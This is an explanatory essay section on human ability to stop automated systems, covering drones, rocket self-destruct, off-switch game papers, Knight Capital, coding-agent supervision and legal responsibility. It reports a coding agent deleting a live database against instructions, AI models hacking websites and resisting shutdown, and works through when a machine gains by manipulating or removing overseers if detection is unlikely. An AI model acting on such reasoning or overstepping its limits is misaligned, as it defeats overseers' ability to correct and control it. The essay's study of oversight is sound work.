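The default behaviour can fail as well. In May 2009 an American Predator drone lost its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to the ground. It did not go back to its base, and the Air Force never found it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). Another Predator disappeared in 2017 after losing its satellite link about 16 hours into a mission. Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019) reports that investigators could not explain why the crew could not restore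 the link.

On 13 September 2009 the crew of a Reaper, a larger armed drone, lost control of it over Afghanistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* states that the drone was on course to leave the country until a crewed aircraft brought it down over a remote area. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that it was heading for Tajikistan, and that controllers sent an F-15E fighter only after repeated attempts to regain control. The fighter stopped the drone with a missile, which would hardly be a practical way to stop a swarm of cheap drones.

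An enemy who learns what a fleet does when it loses contact can exploit that by jamming its communications. A fleet set to halt drops out of the battle, and one set to continue keeps its weapons running while its supervisors are cut off.

### Permission that runs out

Under command by negation, silence counts as permission, but silence can mean either that the supervisor approves or that the link has failed. One remedy is to make permission expire unless someone renews it. The supervisor's console sends a coded renewal at regular intervals, and each one restarts a timer on the machine. If the timer runs out, the machine stops attacking and switches to a safer default. While the timer is running, the supervisor can still veto individual actions.

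A longer timer causes fewer mistaken shutdowns but lets the machine run longer after the link fails. If the console sends a renewal every second and the link loses one in ten at random, a machine that disarms after three missed renewals in a row will disarm by mistake about three times an hour. Waiting for six reduces this to about once in 300 hours, but the machine can then run for up to six seconds after the link has really failed. Real links tend to lose messages in bursts, so a designer would probably need a longer timer than this calculation suggests.

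If the console sends renewals automatically, they show only that the link works, and the supervisor may be asleep. If she has to press a button to renew, each press shows that someone is there, but she may come to press it out of habit, as people do with approval requests.

The military drawback is that jamming can now disarm the weapon. A console that transmits constantly also helps the enemy locate it, and a submerged submarine can't receive ordinary radio at all. Whether the protection is worth these drawbacks depends on the harms in the earlier loss model. With the link down, the human reviews nothing, so *r* is zero. Holding fire is then better by about 1 per action in the parked truck example. In the example of the missile heading for the ship, continuing is better by 47.5. A designer could therefore let permission to attack trucks lapse when the link fails but keep permission to shoot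 down incoming missiles. However, the enemy may jam the link when the machine is most likely to be wrong, which raises *p* and makes continuing less attractive.

Limits built into the weapon give some protection even without a constant signal. A commander could authorise a drone for twenty minutes, inside a marked area, with no more than two missiles. If the link then fails, at most two missiles can hit the wrong target. Under US policy, a weapon that can't finish an engagement within its set time and area is already expected to end it or get input from an operator.

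### A stop outside the software

If a machine's control program freezes, a stop routine inside that program freezes with it. Factory machines therefore usually have an emergency stop on a separate safety circuit. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once, and they coast or brake mechanically.
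- Category 1 uses power to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on, for example to hold a load in position.

Only categories 0 and 1 qualify as emergency stops, because under category 2 a software fault could set the machine moving again. Releasing the stop button must not restart the machine. Designers usually run a small current through the stop circuit whenever the machine may operate, so that a broken wire also stops it, just as a lapsed permission would.

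Cutting all power is dangerous when a machine has no safe "off" state. An aeroplane without power falls on whatever is below it. A better emergency stop for an armed drone would cut the firing circuit and leave the engine and navigation running. The drone could still crash into something, but it could not fire again, even if its targeting software had failed.

Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* that a second component adds no real separation if the first can change its rules, supply all the inputs it accepts, disable it or bypass it. They count the parties whose cooperation an action requires, including anyone who can install updates or replace credentials. When they applied this test to a protocol from their own security company, they found that an action normally needs five independently controlled parties, but only three if someone replaces a certificate.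 They could not establish whether the protocol's veto covered every route to the action. A stop button with its own wiring could fail the same test if the machine's main computer can rewrite the button's software.

### How rockets came to stop themselves

In rocket launches, a machine has taken over the human's job of stopping a rocket that strays off course. Such a rocket can kill people on the ground, so rockets on American launch ranges carry a system to destroy them in flight. For decades an officer on the ground watched the tracking data and sent the destruct command by radio. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* reports that, because the command took time to send, the officer had only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, and could destroy a working rocket by mistake.

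The automated version makes the decision on board the rocket. According to a presentation published by the UN's space office, UNOOSA (2019), duplicate processors compare readings from duplicate navigation sensors with rules loaded before launch. Removing the officer saves 3 to 5 seconds, in which a rocket moving at 2 km per second covers 6 to 10 km. The range can therefore let the rocket go further off course before destroying it. The destruct command also no longer has to cross a radio link, and the system works beyond the horizon.

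Several things made this acceptable. The question is only where the rocket is and where it is heading, and people can answer most of it in advance. NASA describes the equipment as an independent, self-contained unit that applies rules set by range safety officials. In the U.S. Space Force's *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*, the range's chief engineer says his staff still write those rules and their duty to protect the public has not changed.

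The ranges could also test the system without relying on it. *An Autonomous Flight Safety System*, an early development paper by Bull and Lanzi, describes a design that could replace the human or run in parallel. The system flew as a "shadow" backup on several launches, according to Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*. It first served as the main system on a Falcon 9 launch on 19 February 2017, the date given in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*. Officials also wanted cheaper and more frequent launches, so its adoption alone is weak evidence that it is safer than an officer.

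It makes sense for the machine to err towards stopping, because a mistaken stop destroys an expensive rocket but a missed one may kill bystanders. That changes when people are aboard, and NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that the agency must add requirements for crew safety and certify each crewed flight.

A similar unit on a weapon could disarm the weapon whenever it left its permitted area. The unit could not determine whether the people beside a truck were soldiers, because nobody can draw that distinction as a line on a map.

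### The off-switch game

A Phalanx gun follows fixed rules and can't plan around its off switch. A machine that works out its own steps towards a goal might try to prevent people from stopping it, even without an instinct for survival. The AI researcher Stuart Russell explains why with the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't complete its task if it has been switched off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a machine would leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good the action would be for her. The model assigns switching off a value of zero.

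Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting regardless is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. A perfect supervisor would allow only good actions, so deferring to her is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone because her decision reflects information the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad.

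If the supervisor misses half the bad actions and wrongly stops half the good ones, deferring is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 1, and the robot now does better by ignoring her. In this example, deferring is worthwhile only if she stops bad actions at more than four-thirds of the rate at which she stops good ones.

For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is:

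Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the action's real value. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it safe to correct but of little use.

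A machine is sometimes right to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. But the same reasoning can apply to a competent adult. The excellent supervisor in the previous section stopped 90 per cent of wrong actions and 5 per cent of right ones. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, with the payoffs above, acting regardless is worth 9.96 and deferring to her is worth about 9.49. In this model, the machine has less reason to obey her as its error rate, or its own estimate of that rate, falls.

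### Objections to the model

Even a careful supervisor may not be enough if her answers reach the machine imperfectly. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that is 90 per cent sure its user wants a hotel booking. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2 per cent of her replies are misleading, the assistant does better by booking without asking. A noisy link or a user who does not know what she wants could easily cause that many errors.

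Neth also separates learning from deferring, since a machine may have good reason to listen to a human's answer but no reason to follow it. Whether it follows the answer depends on its prior beliefs, which may be as hard for a designer to get right as the goal itself. This is a serious objection, because the game's appeal was that a machine would accept correction even if its designers had not specified its goal perfectly.

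People and machines also know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version its code is written for. Old code does little harm on the wrong version, but new code crashes the computer. If the assistant always asks before running code, the average result is worth 1. If it runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, even though the user never makes a mistake with the information she has. In some cases, giving her more information leads the machine to defer less. An air-defence crew is in a similar position when the system has the radar data and the crew has the flight plans.

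Both versions of the game also assume that waiting does no harm. But a ship with 11 seconds to launch can be lost if the machine waits, which gives even a well-designed machine another reason to act first.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that the game assumes a machine already trying to serve the human. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. The paper proposes a way to modify any goal so that the machine neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead makes the machine value having a working off switch. *The shutdown problem* (2024) shows why such designs are difficult. It proves that machines meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

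### The veto as a cost

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) examines a machine with a "settled" goal, meaning that the machine treats a veto neither as evidence about what it should do nor as a way to catch its own mistakes. It therefore does not expect human intervention to improve anything. If *v* is the chance of a veto and *L* is the resulting loss, the possibility of a veto reduces what the machine can expect to achieve by *vL*. The machine would therefore do better if people used the veto less. This holds for any goal that takes time and does not depend on human welfare.

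The machine may still comply with its supervisors, or it could make itself indispensable, influence them, or try to remove their control. Each option has a downside. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a veto that would mean a loss of 60 for the machine, giving an expected loss of 6. Trying to persuade its supervisors to interfere less means a certain loss of 1 and a 50 per cent chance of recovering 4. There is also a 10 per cent chance that they notice and impose a stop, for a loss of 80. On Clark's formula, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 4 − 1 − 0.1 × (80 − 6) = −6.4, so complying is better. If the chance that they notice falls to 1 per cent, the attempt is worth +0.26. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the machine's choice can depend on the chance of detection.

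Giving a machine the goal of human welfare does not necessarily protect the veto. The machine would have no reason to destroy humanity, but it may still gain from manipulating the few people who can stop it. Clark estimates that about 20,000 people at AI laboratories and regulators oversee systems that affect 8.1 billion. If the machine's goal is to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, the complete loss of those overseers' welfare would reduce the total by only about 2.5 parts in a million. This reasoning does not hold if the goal rules out manipulation or treats the loss of human control as a harm to everyone.

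Clark's central claim follows almost directly from the definition of a settled goal, but the size of the incentive to weaken the veto is unknown. A machine has a reason to keep the veto if it expects people to catch its errors, and it has little to gain from weakening the veto if people rarely have cause to intervene. Clark conjectures that training usually produces settled goals, but concedes that current evidence suggests otherwise. AI models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, though this does not show how often deployed systems would.

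Counting vetoes can be a misleading way to measure oversight. If a crew's vetoes fall from ten a month to one, the crew may have good reason to trust the machine more, or the machine may be showing them less of what they would object to. Comparing the display with a separate recording of the raw sensor data could show which, provided the machine can't alter the recording.

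## What have financial trading and AI software agents shown about stopping machines?

On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, began making trades that nobody had asked for, and staff took about 45 minutes to stop it. The delay came from the people, displays and procedures around the program, not from an enemy jamming the stop command or a program protecting a goal of its own. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

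### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg from sending more orders once it had traded as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

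In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors that would start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check.

When the market opened, the eighth server received orders with that setting and started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

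From about 8.01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9.30, so for almost an hour and a half someone could have prevented all of this by taking the server offline, at very little cost. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held various trades, including those the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, which the unwanted positions passed in less than a second if they grew evenly. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, raise an alarm or block orders, so whoever was watching had to know the limit already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong. Because the account collected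 trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the large positions came from.

Knight then left its technology team to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it correctly. Reverting to the old code is a sensible response to a fault that appears just after an update, but here the old code was the faulty version. Removing the new code made the problem worse by starting Power Peg on those seven servers too.

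Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. If the loss grew evenly, each minute cost about $10 million, and disconnecting the router after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million. A mistaken disconnection would have delayed customers' orders and perhaps lost some business. In the earlier loss model, *W* was so much larger than *M* that even weak evidence of a fault justified stopping first and looking for the cause afterwards. The air traffic controllers in Dekker and Woods's study had a harder choice, because taking over the aircraft could have caused a dangerous situation.

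Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule. The firm had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on leftover test data. Knight fixed that fault but did not examine whether its other systems could also send bad orders unchecked.

### Controls that do not wait for someone to notice

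The market access rule was already in force when Knight's router failed. It requires brokers to automatically block orders before they are sent if they are too large, are too far from the market price, appear to be duplicates or would take the firm past a preset capital limit. Knight did check prices, but that check did not cover the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. It would also have let through any number of repeated orders at ordinary prices. One of Knight's trading groups had some strategies that shut down automatically when their losses reached a limit, so the firm knew how to build such a control.

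American exchanges pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moves too far from its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds. If the S&P 500 index of large companies falls 7 per cent in a day, the whole market normally stops for 15 minutes. These pauses give people time to look into the problem, but only price movements trigger them, so a program that makes thousands of bad trades without moving the price much will not set one off.

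In Europe, trading firms must also give a person the means to intervene. *Article 12 Kill functionality*, part of the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, information that Knight's staff could have used. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets authority, calls this kill function essential when an algorithm is not behaving as expected, but does not require firms to connect all their systems to a single button. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a kill function too, for example to remove duplicated orders or to cancel a firm's orders when the firm can't.

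| Control | What sets it off | Must someone notice the problem? | What it could have done at Knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on each order | An order outside limits on size, price, duplication or capital | No | Blocked most of the bad orders almost from the start |
| Trading pause | A sharp move in the price | No | Interrupted trading in the stocks that moved most |
| Position monitor | Nothing, since it only displays figures | Yes | Showed the problem without stopping it |
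| Kill function | A person's command | Yes | Cancelled orders still waiting at the exchanges |

A kill function that only cancels waiting orders would have done little for Knight, because its orders were becoming completed trades at about 1,500 a second. Staff needed to stop the router from sending new orders. Even after that, Knight would still have held billions of dollars of shares whose prices could move against it.

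Automatic limits also rely on people, who have to choose the numbers in advance. If a limit is so low that it blocks good orders on every busy day, traders will press for a higher one, and after a few increases it may be too high to protect anyone. A limit also catches only the kinds of error that someone thought to describe. A person with a kill function can respond to an error that nobody foresaw, but at Knight the people who saw the positions growing did not stop the router for most of an hour.

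### How people supervise AI agents

An AI agent that writes software is a language model connected to tools. If a user asks it to repair a fault in a website, it reads the relevant files, changes some of them, runs the program and uses the result to decide what to do next, often for dozens of steps. Other agents operate a computer in the same way, through its browser, mouse and keyboard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a trial in 2025 in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. The company recovered the data from a backup. The agent's maker then separated test data from live data, made it easier to restore earlier versions and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

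Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run under either of the arrangements that navies and weapons designers use. By default it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, which is active approval. The user can instead let it approve its own actions, watch, and interrupt when something looks wrong. This is command by negation, except that the agent does not announce each command and wait a few seconds for a veto. An interruption therefore usually stops the rest of the task but may come too late to stop the command that prompted it. On the ten-level scale, this is closer to level 7 than to level 6.

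According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who have to approve each step accept 93 per cent of the requests, and over time they stop paying close attention. The 93 per cent figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would accept the same share if 93 per cent of the proposed actions were good.

### What the usage data show

The best data on how people supervise agents in real work come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from other companies' software that uses Anthropic's models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could see only single actions in the other companies' software, where they analysed a sample of 998,481 actions.

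Experienced users gave Claude Code more freedom but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 used it in more than 40 per cent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. A turn runs from the moment Claude Code starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

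Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that people who turn on automatic approval stop watching. But the rise in interruptions could have other causes. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Turns without approval requests may also run longer, leaving more time to interrupt. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

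Many interruptions had nothing to do with catching an error. In a sample of 500,000, 32 per cent of interruptions were to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked. Another 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. If the 32 per cent also holds for experienced users, they interrupt about 3 turns in 100 to correct the agent or give it missing information.

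This doesn't show whether those users supervise well, because Anthropic counted their interruptions but not the errors they let through. They caught three-quarters of the problems if 4 turns in 100 needed correcting, but only a tenth if 30 did. To find out, researchers would have to check a sample of uninterrupted turns for mistakes, or plant known errors and count how many of them users stop.

Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses are useful because they don't require the user to notice anything. But they don't protect against mistakes the agent is confident about, and Anthropic accepts that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

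In the other companies' software, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. It classed only 0.8 per cent of actions, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, as irreversible. In a sample of nearly a million, that is still about 8,000 actions, though some may have been tests.

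Anthropic concludes that rules should not require people to approve every action, since this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The study also did not compare the harm done with and without such approval. Nearly half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, where people can test the work and undo most changes. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

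The figures stop in early 2026, and people's reliance on agents has grown since. Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and found that average use was 20 hours a week. Most laboratory experiments on attention last only an hour or two. Comparable figures from other developers would show how much of the pattern comes from Claude Code's design, especially its default of asking for approval.

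### A machine in the approver's place

Anthropic has since offered a third setting, in which a second AI model decides whether the agent may go ahead. The agent can read files and edit those in the project without a check. Before riskier actions, such as running most commands, the second model compares the planned action with the user's request. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. If it refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops for a human to review.

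In tests, this checker wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, usually because the checker treated something the user had said as permission. With so few cases, the true share could easily be half that or nearly twice as high. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it later, so the test left out any that everybody missed.

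If one action in 1,000 is wrong, about 17 per cent of the checker's stops are justified, compared with fewer than 2 per cent for the excellent human supervisor in the earlier example, who stopped 90 per cent of wrong actions and 5 per cent of right ones. A mistaken stop by the checker also does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. Anthropic still advises against replacing careful human review with the checker when the stakes are high.

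### When checking a sample beats approving everything

Ghanem, who studies computer security, argues that requiring approval for every action can catch fewer errors than letting the machine act and checking a sample afterwards, because people who face a long stream of mostly correct requests stop examining them. He proposes that a named person define an "envelope" of permitted actions that have limited consequences and can be undone. The machine acts by itself within the envelope, but a supervisor can veto or halt it, and someone later checks a sample of what it did. Actions outside the envelope still need approval.

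He offers this as a hypothesis and has not tested it. He writes that the hypothesis would be wrong if people who approve every action kept catching the same share of errors as the number of actions rose. An example shows how far that share would have to fall before random checks caught more errors. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which ten are wrong, and a reviewer has time to examine 100 carefully, catching 90 per cent of the errors she sees. If she picks the 100 at random, she will see one error on average and catch 0.9. Judged only by the number of errors caught, this is better than glancing at all 1,000 requests in the same time only if glancing catches less than 9 per cent of the errors.

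The comparison changes if she chooses what to check. Suppose eight of the ten errors are among the 100 riskiest actions, such as those that touch passwords or payments. She would catch an average of 7.2 errors by examining those 100, and a reviewer who has to approve every action would need to catch 72 per cent of the errors to match that. Random checks are also more useful if the errors share a cause. They give her about a 61 per cent chance of catching at least one error on the first day and 85 per cent by the end of the second. Once she has caught one, she can correct the fault behind all of them, whereas a reviewer who rejects a bad request in a hurry may never look for the cause.

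But a check made after an action limits the damage only if someone can still undo the action, so Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion for the envelope. He also wants organisations to practise halting their systems and record how long it takes. At Knight, such a drill might have revealed that nobody knew when to disconnect the router.

### The power to stop as a legal duty and a company policy

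The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to stop some AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers "high-risk" AI, including systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

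Most high-risk systems can operate under command by negation because Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must each confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

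None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can act by itself, and the Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes.

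Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed something similar for companies in October 2026, after AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' websites. Mijares Torres (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*, reports that he called for an "emergency brake" that would let someone in authority halt a model at any point in its work. The proposal is a policy statement by the head of a company that sells AI, and it doesn't show how quickly anyone could stop Microsoft's own systems.

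Using a brake mid-task is an abort, and someone has to realise when to use it. Nadella's other proposals address part of that problem. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) reports that he also wants a separate model or mechanism to help verify high-impact recommendations, records that nobody can secretly alter, and limits that the model can't change. The limits could work even if nobody notices a fault, much like a broker's checks on its orders.

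### What carries over to weapons

Of the safeguards used in trading and software, limits checked before each action carry over best to weapons. The faulty drone in the earlier example fired at six wrong targets before its supervisor could stop it. If its weapons had locked after two launches until someone checked the results, it could have hit at most two, however slowly she reacted. A commander can also decide in advance who may stop a weapon and how little evidence they need, so that the crew doesn't let it keep firing while they look for the cause. As in the earlier loss model, stopping before finding the cause makes sense for attacks on parked trucks but can be dangerous in missile defence.

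Trading pauses are harder to copy in war, which has no equivalent of a share price. Other traders could see prices jump within minutes of Knight's error. When a drone hits an ambulance, its supervisor may be told only that it destroyed a vehicle, and may not learn for days that the vehicle was an ambulance.

The largest difference between these fields and weapons is in what people can repair afterwards. An exchange can halt trading and sometimes cancel trades, Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, and a company can restore a deleted database from a copy. The repair may be incomplete, as Knight's $460 million loss shows, but nobody can undo a strike that has killed people. Partly for this reason, Ghanem limits his framework to software and says that machines acting in the physical world, where reversal is often impossible, need separate treatment. Checking a sample of strikes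 afterwards can help prevent later mistakes, but any strike that might kill the wrong people has to be checked before the weapon fires.

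## Who is responsible when nobody stopped the machine?

When a weapon that fires only with an operator's approval hits the wrong people, investigators can ask the operator why she approved the attack. Under command by negation, there may be no such decision to ask about, because the supervisor simply did not press a button. She may have agreed with the attack or never looked at it, and most people would judge those two cases very differently.

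Other people bought the machine, chose its settings and switched it on. But the supervisor was the last person who could have prevented the harm, so she tends to attract attention first. If Baum and Laux are right that a supervisor who lets a launch proceed has not caused it, blaming her needs a basis other than causation.

### When a failure to act deserves blame

In England and most American states, a stranger who watches a child drown in a shallow pond commits no crime. A lifeguard who does the same may be guilty of manslaughter, because he took on a duty to rescue swimmers. A person supervising a machine is more like the lifeguard, because stopping the machine is her job.

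A duty alone does not make a person responsible. She must also have known of the danger, or been able to know of it by doing her job properly, and she must have had the ability and enough time to prevent the harm. Devitt (2023) gives similar conditions for moral responsibility in *Meaningful Human Command*: the person must decide freely, know the circumstances and be able to act on her decision.

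The table applies these conditions to two invented supervisors. One has 10 seconds to veto the launch of a ship's interceptor, and the other has 10 minutes to veto a drone strike on a building.

| | 10 seconds | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Watch the display and stop any launch that is plainly wrong | The same, and look into anything doubtful |
| Knowledge | What the display shows | Also what she could learn by moving the camera, asking nearby troops or checking a list of protected sites |
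| Ability | The stop works, and she may use it without asking anyone | The same, and she can also order a delay |
| Time | Enough to react to an obvious sign | Enough to investigate, if this is the only strike |

The first supervisor deserves blame if she left her post or let the launch go ahead when the display marked the contact as friendly. She deserves little blame for believing a display that labelled an airliner as a missile. The second supervisor has fewer excuses. If the building was a school on the list of protected sites, she can't defend herself by saying that nobody told her.

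But a 10-minute window does not always give her 10 minutes to review a strike. If the drones announce a new strike every 30 seconds, she has 20 windows open at once and an average of 30 seconds for each. Her employer can still write "stop every unlawful strike" into her job description, but it can't fairly blame her for failing to do what nobody could.

### The duty to call off an attack

The laws of war impose a duty to stop some attacks. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Armed forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For operations at sea or in the air, the article requires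 only "all reasonable precautions". The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules.

The article does not specify who must cancel the attack. It most naturally covers anyone who can stop it, including a supervisor who can veto or abort it.

The duty to cancel an attack applies only once a mistake becomes "apparent". The computers aboard the USS Vincennes held data showing that the Iranian airliner was climbing, but the captain believed it was attacking. If a weapon's software holds evidence of a mistake and never displays it, the mistake has not become apparent to any person, and the supervisor has not broken the duty. Read alone, the rule would therefore favor designs that keep such evidence off the screen. The duty to verify targets partly corrects this because it falls on planners, who can refuse to use a weapon that doesn't show its supervisor the necessary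 information.

The article also doesn't ban weapons that nobody can recall after launch, such as an artillery shell or a Harpy, but the people who launch them have to be surer beforehand.

### Command responsibility

Breaking Article 57 does not by itself make anyone a war criminal. The International Criminal Court can convict a commander who used a weapon to attack civilians, but prosecutors generally have to prove that he intended the result or was virtually certain of it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) points out that recklessness is not enough.

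Suppose a commander sends out a weapon that picks the wrong target once in every 100 attacks. An error in any one attack is far from virtually certain, but over 500 attacks at least one error is more than 99 per cent likely. A prosecutor could still hardly call that an intention to kill civilians, since any army that fires enough artillery can expect some shells to go astray.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the court, also makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or report them for prosecution. The crimes must result from his failure to control those forces properly, although the court's judges have disagreed about how strictly to apply that condition.

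Command responsibility seems well suited to command by negation, because it deals with a superior who did not step in. In the Halilović case, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described it as "responsibility for an omission". The judges said that a commander answers for his own failure to act, in proportion to the gravity of his soldiers' crimes, but does not share the soldiers' guilt.

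However, the rule was designed for human subordinates who commit crimes, such as a soldier who knowingly shoots a prisoner. A machine that mistakes an ambulance for an army truck has no criminal intent, so there may be no crime for its commander to answer for. The commander also cannot discipline the machine or send it for trial.

Buchan and Tsagourias think courts can adapt the doctrine. In their view, a machine is enough like a subordinate if it operates within a system that lets the commander direct, monitor and withdraw it. They also argue that a "crime" here need only mean the prohibited act, such as an attack on civilians, whatever the attacker's state of mind. A commander who lets a mentally ill soldier kill civilians is responsible even if the soldier is not.

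That example does not settle the matter. A sane soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a truck usually commits no war crime either, and most machine errors are closer to his mistake than to the killing by the mentally ill soldier. If the prohibited act alone were enough for command liability, commanders would also become liable for failing to prevent many honest mistakes by their human troops, which would change the law considerably.

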